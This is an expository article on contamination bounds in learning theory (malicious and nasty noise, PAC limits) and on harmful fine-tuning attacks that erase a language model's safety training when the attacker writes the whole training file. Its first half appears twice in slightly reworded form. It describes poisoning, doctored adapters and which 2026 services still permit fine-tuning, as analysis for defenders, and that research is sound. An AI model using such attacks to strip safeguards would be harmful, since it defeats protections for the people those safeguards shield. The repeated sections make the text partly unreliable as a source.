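# Contamination bounds in learning theory and attackers who supply all the fine-tuning data

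## Training data, fine-tuning and who controls them

A contamination bound is a theorem that if an adversary controls no more than a certain share of the training examples, a suitable method still produces an answer within a certain error, whatever the adversary does with that share. Statisticians and computer scientists began proving such bounds decades before anyone trained a large language model. They often had a small share in mind, as in a data set where a few percent of the measurements are faulty or a few percent of the emails are malicious.

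Fine-tuning a language model fits poorly with theorems that assume only a few percent of the training examples are bad. To fine-tune a model is to train it further on new examples, and the person who orders the training usually supplies them. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests can write the whole training file, so that 100 percent of the examples are bad. It isn't obvious how the theorems are useful in such cases, but researchers still discuss them with terms from the older work, including "poisoning".

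### Learners, examples and distributions

The basic terms are easiest to see in a spam filter. Someone has a pile of old emails, each with a label, "spam" or "not spam". One email together with its label is a training example. The learner is the procedure that goes through the pile and produces a rule for labelling new emails. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the learner as a function that takes N pairs (x, y), where x is the email and y its label, and returns a rule f. A common procedure is to pick the rule that makes this quantity as small as possible:

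Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over all the training examples. The loss ℓ is a penalty for getting a label wrong, ρ(f) is a penalty for complicated rules, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. Without the second penalty, the learner could do well by memorising the training examples. Each example adds one term to the sum, so whoever writes an example influences the rule through that one term.

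The emails in the pile come from a training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of email and label. Many methods assume that future emails will come from the same distribution. If they don't, a low error on the pile is poor evidence of a low error later. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over the training emails can easily break this assumption. In one of their examples, a spammer is planning a campaign to sell watches, and the filter is periodically retrained on incoming mail. Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that contain the words of the sales pitch in a different order. A filter that considers only individual words can't distinguish these messages from the pitch, so it learns to treat the words as innocent and later lets the pitch through.

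This spammer is one correspondent among many, and the rest of the mail is honest and moves the rule toward correct classifications. The bad share, written η, is the fraction of training examples that the attacker controls. If there are 10,000 emails and η = 0.02, the attacker controls 200 of them. The other 9,800 come from the clean distribution, the source of honest examples, and the theorist judges the finished rule by how well it does on that distribution.

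### How a language model gets its training

A language model is also a rule that comes out of training. It takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them, determine the rule. Training changes these numbers in small steps, each intended to lower the loss on a handful of examples.

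In the first stage, pretraining, the examples are stretches of text from web pages, books and computer code written by a huge number of people. An attacker who publishes some doctored web pages controls a tiny share of this text, so the spam filter is a reasonable analogy.

The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so its developer adds safety training to teach it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the two usual techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as a safe reply to a harmful question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns from people's preferences between answers. The released model is the model after this stage, before anyone outside the developer trains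 it further.

After a developer trains a language model, others fine-tune it, for example to match a company's tone of voice or to sort insurance claims. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" for any process that updates a model's parameters to adapt it to a task. This excludes prompting, which doesn't change the parameters. Some methods adjust every weight. Others, of which LoRA is the best known, use fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on called an adapter.

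It makes more sense to calculate η separately for each training run than over all the data the model has ever seen. Pretraining text adds no term to the fine-tuning loss and affects the run only through the starting weights. The same is true of the safety training data, unless whoever runs the job mixes some of it back in. A customer's fifty examples are a negligible amount compared with the pretraining data, but if they make up the whole fine-tuning file and the customer wrote them all, η = 1 for that run. This case is called full control.

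Huang and colleagues use a different ratio, p, the percentage of harmful examples in the data that a user uploads. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are ordinary, so p is 10 percent. If the customer is the attacker, η is still 1, because the attacker also chose the 900 ordinary examples, perhaps as camouflage, and they may not resemble draws from an honest source. But η is 0.1 if the customer is an honest victim who collected the examples from the web, where a stranger had planted the 100 harmful ones. A contamination bound at η = 0.1 might apply to the honest customer's file but can't be assumed to apply to the attacker's. The two files could be identical, so inspecting their contents alone wouldn't reveal which is which.

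### Uploading data and downloading weights

Li and colleagues classify attackers by their access. The most common assumption in the research is that the attacker adds bad samples to the fine-tuning data without changing the model's parameters. An attacker can also publish a doctored adapter and wait for people to download it. Attackers most clearly have full control of the fine-tuning data in two other cases, when they are customers of a fine-tuning service or when they hold the model's weights.

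OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* shows roughly how a fine-tuning service works. The customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of at least ten examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI trains the model, keeps the updated weights on its own servers, and gives the customer an identifier to use when sending requests to the tuned model.

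The customer also has some say over the length of the training. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists settings for the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), the size of the adapter, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. But the provider wrote the training algorithm, decides which settings to offer and hosts the result. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender is the provider and has full control over safety training, fine-tuning and deployment. Such a provider could read the customer's training file, add examples of its own, or decline to serve the finished model. According to the same survey, defenders don't usually consider repeating the safety training after each customer's job, because it would cost too much and might undo the customization that the customer paid for.

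Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, where "supplying every example" means something slightly different because the customer doesn't write the answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a procedure in which the customer provides prompts and a reward function for scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It's not clear that η, a fraction of examples, is the right measure for this. Still, a hostile customer would supply both the prompts and the standard of success, which seems close enough to full control.

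The alternative is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. The holder then picks the data, the training algorithm and the number of steps, and keeps the resulting model. No provider checks the training file or controls access to the tuned model. The holder could also skip the training data and edit the weights directly, which Li and colleagues count as a separate form of access. The holder's limits are computing power, money, skill and patience. The developer can prepare the model before publishing it, but can't control later training or recall the copies.

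A hostile customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service supplies all the training data, and so does an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model. Both cases therefore have the same contamination rate, η = 1, but they differ in what the defender controls. The provider still controls the training algorithm and the finished model, while the developer of an open-weight model controls neither.

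### Which services exist in late 2026

The first route has narrowed unevenly during 2026. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until their base models are retired, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

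Google is moving the other way. In November 2026, Google Cloud offered three ways to tune its Gemini models: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (where the customer supplies pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement fine-tuning. As of August, reinforcement fine-tuning was open for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are fairly recent models.

Amazon's Bedrock platform now offers customers fewer models to fine-tune. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed text models from Amazon, Meta and Anthropic. The only Anthropic model was Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs on any model in its "Legacy" state, the last months before retirement. Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy in March in the one region where customers could fine-tune it, and was retired there on September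 10. Meta's Llama 3.2 models were gone by July, and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 became Legacy on September 30. Of the text models on the July list, only Amazon's Nova family remains open to new fine-tuning jobs.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, is allowing fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI itself. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027. For everyone else, training was to end when the base models retired in October 2026. In May, Microsoft also announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access.

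Unvetted customers can pay to fine-tune fewer closed models than a year ago, and none of OpenAI's, but this does not end the problem of attackers who supply all the fine-tuning data.

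## Training data, fine-tuning and who controls them

A contamination bound is a theorem about learning from partly bad data. If an adversary controls no more than a certain share of the training examples, the theorem guarantees that a suitable method still produces an answer within a certain error, whatever the adversary does with that share. Statisticians and computer scientists began proving such bounds decades before anyone trained a large language model. They often had a small share in mind, such as a few percent of faulty measurements or malicious emails.

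Fine-tuning a language model doesn't fit the assumption that only a few percent of the training examples are bad. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples, and the person who requests the training usually supplies them. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop refusing dangerous requests can write the whole training file, so that 100 percent of the examples are bad. It isn't obvious how useful a theorem that assumes a few percent is in such cases. Researchers nevertheless describe them using terms from the older work, including "poisoning".

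### Learners, examples and distributions

The basic terms are easiest to see in a spam filter. Someone has a pile of old emails, each with a label, "spam" or "not spam". One email together with its label is a training example. The learner is the procedure that goes through the pile and produces a rule for labelling new emails. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the learner as a function that takes N pairs (x, y), where x is the email and y its label, and returns a rule f. A common procedure is to pick the rule that makes this quantity as small as possible:

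Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The loss ℓ penalises wrong labels, ρ(f) penalises complicated rules, and λ sets how much the second penalty counts. Without the second penalty, the learner could do well by memorising the training examples. Each training example adds one term to the sum, so whoever writes an example influences the rule through that term.

The training emails are drawn from a training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of email and label. Many methods assume that future emails will come from the same distribution. Otherwise a low error on the training emails would be poor evidence of a low error later. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over the training emails can easily break this assumption. In one of their examples, a spammer is planning a campaign to sell watches, and the filter periodically retrains on incoming mail.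 Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that contain the words of the sales pitch in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words can't tell these messages from the sales pitch, so it learns to treat the words as harmless and later lets the pitch through.

This spammer is one of many senders, and the honest mail from the others helps the filter learn the right rule. The fraction of training examples that the attacker controls is the bad share, written η. If there are 10,000 training emails and η = 0.02, the attacker controls 200 of them. The other 9,800 come from the clean distribution, the source of honest examples, and the theorist judges the finished rule by how well it does on that distribution.

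### How a language model gets its training

A language model is also a rule that comes out of training. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them, determine the rule. Training changes these numbers in small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a handful of examples.

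In pretraining, the first stage, the examples are passages from web pages, books and computer code written by a huge number of people. An attacker who publishes some doctored web pages controls a tiny share of this text, so the spam filter is a reasonable analogy.

The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including harmful text, so its developer adds safety training, which teaches it to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the two usual techniques in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as a safe reply to a harmful question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's preferences between answers. The released model is the model after safety training, before anyone else trains it further.

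Others then fine-tune the model, for example to give it a company's tone of voice or to make it sort insurance claims. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" for any process that updates a model's parameters to adapt it to a task. Prompting doesn't count because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Some methods adjust every weight. Others use less compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA is the best known of these.

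It makes more sense to calculate η for each fine-tuning run than over all the data the model has ever been trained on. A person who writes the whole fine-tuning file then has η = 1, a case called full control. A customer's fifty examples are a tiny fraction of the pretraining data, but that data adds no term to the fine-tuning loss and affects the run only through the starting weights. The same is true of the safety training data, unless whoever runs the job mixes some of it back in.

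Huang and colleagues use a different ratio, p, the percentage of harmful examples in the data that a user uploads. Suppose a customer uploads 100 harmful examples and 900 ordinary ones, so p is 10 percent. If the customer is the attacker, η is still 1, because the attacker also chose the 900 ordinary examples, perhaps as camouflage, and nothing guarantees that they resemble draws from an honest source. If the customer is honest and collected all 1,000 examples from the web, where a stranger had planted the 100 harmful ones, η is 0.1 and the customer is the victim. The two files could be identical, so nobody could tell from the contents alone which one came from the attacker. A contamination bound for η = 0.1 might cover the honest customer's file, but it doesn't cover the attacker's.

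### Uploading data and downloading weights

Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they have access to. Researchers most often assume that the attacker slips bad samples into the fine-tuning data without changing the model's parameters. An attacker can also publish a doctored adapter for others to download. Attackers most clearly control all the fine-tuning data in two other cases, when they are customers of a fine-tuning service or when they hold the model's weights.

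OpenAI's service shows roughly how fine-tuning services work. According to its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer chooses a base model and uploads a file of at least ten examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give. OpenAI runs the training, which updates the model's weights, and returns an identifier for the tuned model. The customer sends requests to that identifier, and the model answers from OpenAI's servers, where the weights remain.

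The customer also has some control over how the training runs. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes settings for the number of epochs (complete passes through the data), the size of the adapter, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. But the provider wrote the training algorithm, runs it on its own machines, decides which settings to offer and hosts the result. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the defender is the provider and has full control over safety training, fine-tuning and deployment. The provider could then read the customer's training file, add examples of its own, or decline to serve the finished model. According to the same survey, defenders don't usually consider repeating the safety training after each customer's job. It would cost too much and might undo the customization the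 customer paid for.

Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, where "supplying every example" has a slightly different meaning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the procedure. The customer provides prompts and a reward function, which scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer writes none of the answers but decides which ones are rewarded. It's not clear that η, a fraction of examples, is the right measure for this. Still, a hostile customer would choose both the prompts and how answers are scored, which seems close enough to full control.

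The alternative is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters. The holder then picks the data, the training algorithm and the number of steps, and keeps the resulting model. No provider checks the training data or mediates use of the tuned model. The holder could also skip the training data and edit the weights directly. The holder's limits are computing power, money, skill and patience. The developer can prepare the model before publishing it, but can't control later training or recall the copies.

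The share of bad data, η, is 1 both when a hostile customer fine-tunes a provider's model and when an attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, so η alone can't distinguish the two cases. They differ greatly in what the defender still controls. The provider doesn't control the data but still controls the training algorithm and the finished model, while the developer of an open-weight model no longer controls any of the three.

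### Which services exist in late 2026

Access to fine-tuning through hosted services has narrowed unevenly during 2026. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7 it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models are retired, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027.

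Google has kept its fine-tuning service going. In November 2026, Google Cloud offered three ways to tune its Gemini models: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (where the customer supplies pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement fine-tuning. As of August, reinforcement fine-tuning covered Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Of the text models that AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed in July 2026, only Amazon's own Nova family remains open to new fine-tuning jobs on the Bedrock platform. The list also included models from Meta and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from early 2024. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new fine-tuning jobs on any model that has entered its "Legacy" state, the last months before retirement. Claude 3 Haiku entered that state in March in the one region where customers could tune it,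 and was retired there on September 10. Meta's Llama 3.2 models were retired on July 7, and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 became Legacy on September 30.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, plans to allow fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI does. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can keep fine-tuning GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027. For everyone else, fine-tuning was to end when the base models retired in October 2026. In May, Microsoft also announced a gated release of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5.

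A newcomer with bad intentions therefore has fewer closed models to choose from, and none at OpenAI. It is unclear how much this matters, because existing customers can also be hostile. The cloud companies also fine-tune open models on request. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* gives Llama 3.1 as an example, and Microsoft mentions a customer that tuned Ministral-3B. Anyone a service turns away can download such models and train them elsewhere.

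### The case of 100 percent

The idea of an attacker who supplies all the training data predates all these services. Barreno and colleagues describe the fraction of the training data that an attacker controls as an important limitation on what the attacker can do. If the attacker has arbitrary control over all of it, they write, "it is difficult to see how the learner can learn anything useful". They add that certain learning strategies that draw on the predictions of several experts can make even this attacker's task harder. They then focus mainly on intermediate cases and ask how much influence an attacker needs to defeat the learner.

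Assuming that the attacker controls only part of the training data was sensible for spam filters, since there would be little reason to train a filter only on a spammer's mail. The spam-filter work models training as a game between an attacker, who alters or selects data, and a defender, who chooses the training procedure. It also assumes that the learner can get the true labels, for instance from a person who sorts the training emails by hand, so a spammer may write an email without controlling its label. In supervised fine-tuning through a service, the provider still chooses the training procedure, but the customer writes both the prompts and the answers, so an attacker who is a customer controls the labels too. An attacker who downloads the weights controls both the data and the training procedure.

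The first question is what remains of the guarantees when η = 1. A theorem that holds at 2 percent contamination might weaken gradually as the share grows, fail at some threshold, or become vacuous by 100 percent, and perhaps some other quantity can replace the share in the guarantees. The second question is what "poisoning" means when the attacker supplies all the data. The spammer corrupts a filter that belongs to someone else, whereas on Bedrock, AWS trains a separate copy of the model that only the customer can access, and a hostile customer gets exactly the model that training on its data produces.

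## Malicious noise: the share of bad examples a learner can tolerate

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of successful learning, and in 1985 he added an adversary to it. The contamination bounds of learning theory developed from those two definitions.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Suppose a fixed rule c sorts emails correctly. The learner knows a class of candidate rules that contains c, but doesn't know which of them is c. It receives emails drawn at random from the clean distribution, each labeled by c, and outputs a rule h, its hypothesis. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a new email from the same distribution.

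Valiant's definition of learning, later called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires that a learner's hypothesis be very likely to have a small error. In the version in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), someone picks two small numbers, ε and δ, and the learner must output a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of emails. The target error ε allows for rare emails that the training sample may miss, and δ allows for the chance that the random sample is very unrepresentative.

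The "every distribution" requirement is less harsh than it sounds, because the learner is tested on the same distribution it was trained on. An email too rare to appear in training adds little to the error.

### What the adversary knows and may do

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned Valiant's 1985 idea into the form that later papers build on. Their learner has one source of positive examples (say, spam) and one of negative examples (legitimate mail). Each source has its own clean distribution, and the hypothesis must have an error below ε on both. Under malicious noise, each request to a source returns a clean example with probability 1 − η and any email the adversary chooses with probability η. Because η is a probability for each example, the actual fraction of bad examples in a sample varies a little around η.

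The adversary knows the true rule, both clean distributions, η and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li at first assume that the adversary can't foresee the learner's future coin flips or the honest examples still to come, but they add that their results hold without this assumption. The adversary doesn't choose when it gets to supply an example, and it can't alter the honest examples that arrive in between.

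The definition requires η to be below 1/2. At 1/2, the adversary could fill half of the spam pile with ordinary legitimate mail and half of the legitimate pile with ordinary spam. The two piles would look the same, so no algorithm could learn from them to tell spam from legitimate mail.

The adversary changes only the training data. Kearns and Li measure the learner's error on the clean distributions, just as they would without an adversary. They stress that they don't ask the learner to "fit the noise", meaning to predict what the corrupted sources will produce next.

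### Why the bad share must stay below the target error

The actual limit is far below 1/2. Kearns and Li's Theorem 1 shows that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η is at least ε/(1 + ε), however many examples it gets and however long it computes. The theorem needs only the mild condition that the class contains two rules, c₁ and c₂, that agree on two inputs and disagree on two others. Both rules must label v positive and x negative, while c₁ labels u positive and w negative and c₂ does the reverse.

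In the spam example, let u be a watch offer, v a phishing message, w a newsletter and x a note from a colleague. Both rules classify the phishing message as spam and the colleague's note as legitimate. Rule c₁ classifies the watch offer as spam and the newsletter as legitimate, and c₂ swaps those two labels.

The proof uses clean distributions in which the emails that c₁ and c₂ label differently are rare. If c₁ is the true rule, the clean spam source produces watch offers with probability ε and phishing with probability 1 − ε. The clean legitimate source produces newsletters with probability ε and notes from colleagues with probability 1 − ε. If c₂ is the true rule, watch offers and newsletters swap sources. For any ε up to 1/2, each email makes up at least ε of its own source, so a deterministic hypothesis with an error below ε must label all four correctly. No deterministic hypothesis can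 do this under both rules, because they label watch offers differently.

The adversary now adds to each pile the disputed email that doesn't belong there. If c₁ is true, the adversary puts newsletters in the spam pile and watch offers in the legitimate pile. If c₂ is true, the adversary does the opposite. The spam pile then has these probabilities:

| Email in the spam pile | If c₁ is true | If c₂ is true |
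|---|---|---|
| u, watch offer | (1 − η)ε, honest | η, planted |
| v, phishing | (1 − η)(1 − ε), honest | (1 − η)(1 − ε), honest |
| w, newsletter | η, planted | (1 − η)ε, honest |

The two columns have the same numbers when η = (1 − η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε). The legitimate pile gives the same equation, with x in place of v. At this value of η, the learner's data have the same distribution whichever rule is true, and so do the hypotheses it outputs. If it outputs a good hypothesis for c₁ with probability at least 1 − δ, it must fail for c₂ with probability at least 1 − δ. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only adds more draws from the same distribution. If η is larger than ε/(1 + ε), the adversary can use the surplus to supply honest examples, so the attack still works, even at η = 1.

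With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If the learner asks for 1,100 examples from each source, then on average the spam pile will contain 900 phishing messages, 100 watch offers and 100 newsletters, and the legitimate pile will contain 900 notes from colleagues, 100 watch offers and 100 newsletters. The learner cannot tell from these examples whether the adversary planted the newsletters in the spam pile and the watch offers in the legitimate pile, or the watch offers in the spam pile and the newsletters in the legitimate pile.

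The same numbers show why it matters which distribution the error refers to. A learner that settles on c₁ disagrees with 1/11 of the received examples, whichever rule is true. Judged on the received data, it would always meet the 10 percent target. Judged on the clean distributions, its error is zero if c₁ is true and 10 percent in each pile if c₂ is true, which is a failure, since the error has to be below 10 percent. (This measure can also miss misbehaviour on inputs that are rare in clean data, as with backdoors.)

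*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof with a single source and two emails. The two rules agree on a common email, with probability 1 − ε, and disagree on a rare one, with probability ε. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends the learner the rare email with the wrong label. The rare email has right and wrong labels equally often when (1 − η)ε = η, so the limit is again ε/(1 + ε).

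A hypothesis can get around the theorem by flipping a coin to classify each watch offer or newsletter. Its error would then be ε/2 in each pile, whichever rule is true, so it would pass. Theorem 1 therefore does not hold for randomized hypotheses, although Kearns and Li remark that all their results do. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, found that the limit for such hypotheses is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is about 16.7 percent at ε = 0.1, but they could get close to it only with enormous samples. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gave an algorithm that does so with samples of reasonable size. Randomization thus roughly doubles the tolerable share when ε is small, but that share still shrinks to zero along with ε.

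### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

Kearns and Li prove that when η is below ε/4, a learner can succeed by picking the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples.

The true rule disagrees only with planted examples, so on average it disagrees with less than ε/4 of each pile. Now take a bad hypothesis, one that gets at least a fraction ε of clean spam wrong. The best the adversary can do for it is to plant only examples that agree with it. Even then, it agrees with a random example from the spam pile with probability at most

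(1 − η)(1 − ε) + η = 1 − ε(1 − η).

Since η is below 1/4, this is at most 1 − 3ε/4. The bad hypothesis therefore disagrees with at least 3ε/4 of the pile on average, while the true rule disagrees with less than ε/4. A cut-off at ε/2 separates the two if the sample is large enough for the observed fractions to be close to their averages.

Kearns and Li also calculate how large that is. The probability that a particular bad hypothesis disagrees with no more than ε/2 of m examples is at most e^(−mε/24). If there are |H| candidate hypotheses, the probability that any bad one gets through is at most |H| times as large. Making this no more than δ/2 requires

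m ≥ (24/ε)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)).

With a million candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 4,200 examples from each source are enough for the guarantee to hold at any η below 2.5 percent, and the learner doesn't need to identify the bad examples.

The factor of 4 comes more from the simplicity of the proof than from a weakness in the method. According to Blanc, it is well known that the rule with the fewest disagreements reaches an error of about η/(1 − η). Solving the limit in Theorem 1 for ε gives the same value, so no method that outputs deterministic hypotheses can do better in general.

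The closer η comes to the limit, the more examples the learner needs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues write η = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ, so that Δ is the distance from the limit. Their results use the VC dimension d, a measure of how rich a class of rules is: the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that any learner needs on the order of

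ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples. The four emails suggest where the first term comes from. Just below the limit, the honest disputed email is slightly more common in the spam pile than the planted one, by (1 + ε)Δ. To detect such a small difference between two frequencies of about ε, a learner needs roughly ε/Δ² draws.

Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements takes more examples, on the order of dε/Δ². With ε = 0.1, d = 100 and η one percentage point below the limit, the lower bound is about 11,000 examples and the fewest-disagreements method needs about 100,000. With η a tenth of a percentage point below the limit, the figures are about 200,000 and 10 million. These are rough estimates because the formulas omit constants. For some simple classes, such as unions of at most d intervals on a line, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found efficient algorithms that roughly match the lower bound.

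### A fast algorithm for linear separators

These results don't account for computing time. Finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can mean trying every candidate, which is impractical for large classes. Kearns and Li give a general method that avoids this search. They take any fast learner that needs s examples when the data are clean, run it many times on small fresh samples in the hope that at least one contains no bad examples, and then test all the resulting hypotheses on more data. This method tolerates a share of bad examples of roughly (ln s)/s, which is small if the learner needs many examples.

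For some classes, researchers have found better methods. A linear separator, or halfspace, classifies an input of n numbers by comparing a weighted sum of them with a threshold. In *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) study the case in which the clean inputs are spread evenly over an n-dimensional ball and the boundary passes through its centre. Without an adversary, a learner can find the boundary simply by reversing the sign of every number in each negative example, averaging all the examples, and using the average as the weights.

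An adversary can shift this average most effectively with bad examples that all pull in about the same direction, but these also increase the spread along that direction. The algorithm therefore finds the direction in which the examples are most spread out. If the spread is suspiciously large, it deletes the examples farthest out along that direction and repeats the search. Once no direction has a suspiciously large spread, it takes the average. Some bad examples remain, but they are too scattered to shift the average much.

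Klivans and colleagues prove that with m examples, each round of deletion removes at least 4m(log m)/n bad examples and at most 6n log m clean ones. They take m to be at least about n³, so few of the deleted examples are clean. The algorithm tolerates a bad share on the order of ε²/log(n/ε), which falls only slowly as n grows, whereas the rates for earlier fast algorithms fell as a power of n. However, ε² is much smaller than ε when the target error ε is small, and the guarantee depends on the assumption about the clean inputs. According to *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024), much later work has looked for fast algorithms with the best possible tolerance, usually under extra conditions.

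### Random label noise

Learners can tolerate far more noise when no adversary chooses the errors. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) assumes that all the examples come from the clean distribution and that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A learner can then tolerate any η below 1/2.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose a hypothesis has an error of R on clean data. It disagrees with a noisy example if the label is right and the hypothesis is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and the hypothesis is right, which has probability η(1 − R). The sum is

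η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as the noise rate η is below 1/2, a hypothesis's expected disagreement with the noisy labels grows with its true error R, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of the hypotheses. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 40 percent of the examples on average, and a rule with a 10 percent error disagrees with 42 percent. The true rule still disagrees with fewer examples, but the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, so it takes more data to detect.

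If the learner knows that η is at most some η_b below 1/2, a sufficient number of examples is

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

With a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 again, that is about 87,500 examples for noise of up to 40 percent, and about 8.75 million for noise of up to 49 percent. Under malicious noise of 9.1 percent or more, deterministic hypotheses cannot reach the same target error with any amount of data. Fast algorithms often exist for random label noise too. Kearns showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* that a class is learnable despite such noise if an efficient algorithm can learn it from estimated frequencies rather than individual examples.

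Malicious noise is harder to tolerate than random errors partly because the adversary can choose the emails as well as the labels. Diochnos also considers an adversary who gets the same random opportunities and can decide each time whether to falsify the label, but can't change the email. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more data against this adversary than against random errors, and it still works for η close to 1/2. This is because every email keeps its natural frequency, and on average most of its labels remain correct. The malicious adversary of Theorem 1 can use every opportunity on rare emails, where a few false examples are enough to cancel out the correct ones.

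### Nasty noise

The malicious adversary can change only examples that are selected at random. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced an adversary who sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. This is closer to what people usually mean by an attack. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for adversaries who have a budget and can choose their targets, and uses "noise" when the examples they may change are selected at random.

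The nasty adversary can choose which examples to replace, so it can remove true evidence as well as add false evidence. In the two-email version of the proof, honest copies of the rare email make up a share ε of the sample. The malicious adversary has to add about one false copy for each honest one. The nasty adversary can replace half of the honest copies with false ones, which corrupts only ε/2 of the sample. For deterministic hypotheses, the best achievable error is therefore about 2η, compared with η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. A learner can no longer guarantee 10 percent error once about 5 percent of the examples are bad, compared with 9.1 percent under malicious noise. Blanc shows that randomized hypotheses can reduce the error to 3η/2, or to η if the learner knows the clean distribution of the inputs.

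If computing time is unlimited, then, the shares of malicious and nasty noise a learner can tolerate differ only by a constant factor. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this also holds for algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially. The answer depends on whether the learner has to cope with every clean distribution.

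If it does, a fast learner that withstands malicious noise at rate η can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate. The main step of the proof treats the adversary's deletions as a change in the clean distribution, which is harmless to a learner that works for every distribution. Blanc and colleagues summarize the loss of accuracy as a rise in the error from ε to 1.01ε, but that can't be right close to the limit, where nasty noise forces the error to almost double. Blanc's 2026 paper more plausibly puts the error under nasty noise at about τ(1 − η) + η, where τ is the error under malicious noise, and states that no general conversion can do better. The extra η makes sense because the final test still includes the part of the clean distribution that the adversary deleted from the training data. For η = 1/11 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of exactly 2η = 2/11,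 or about 18 percent.

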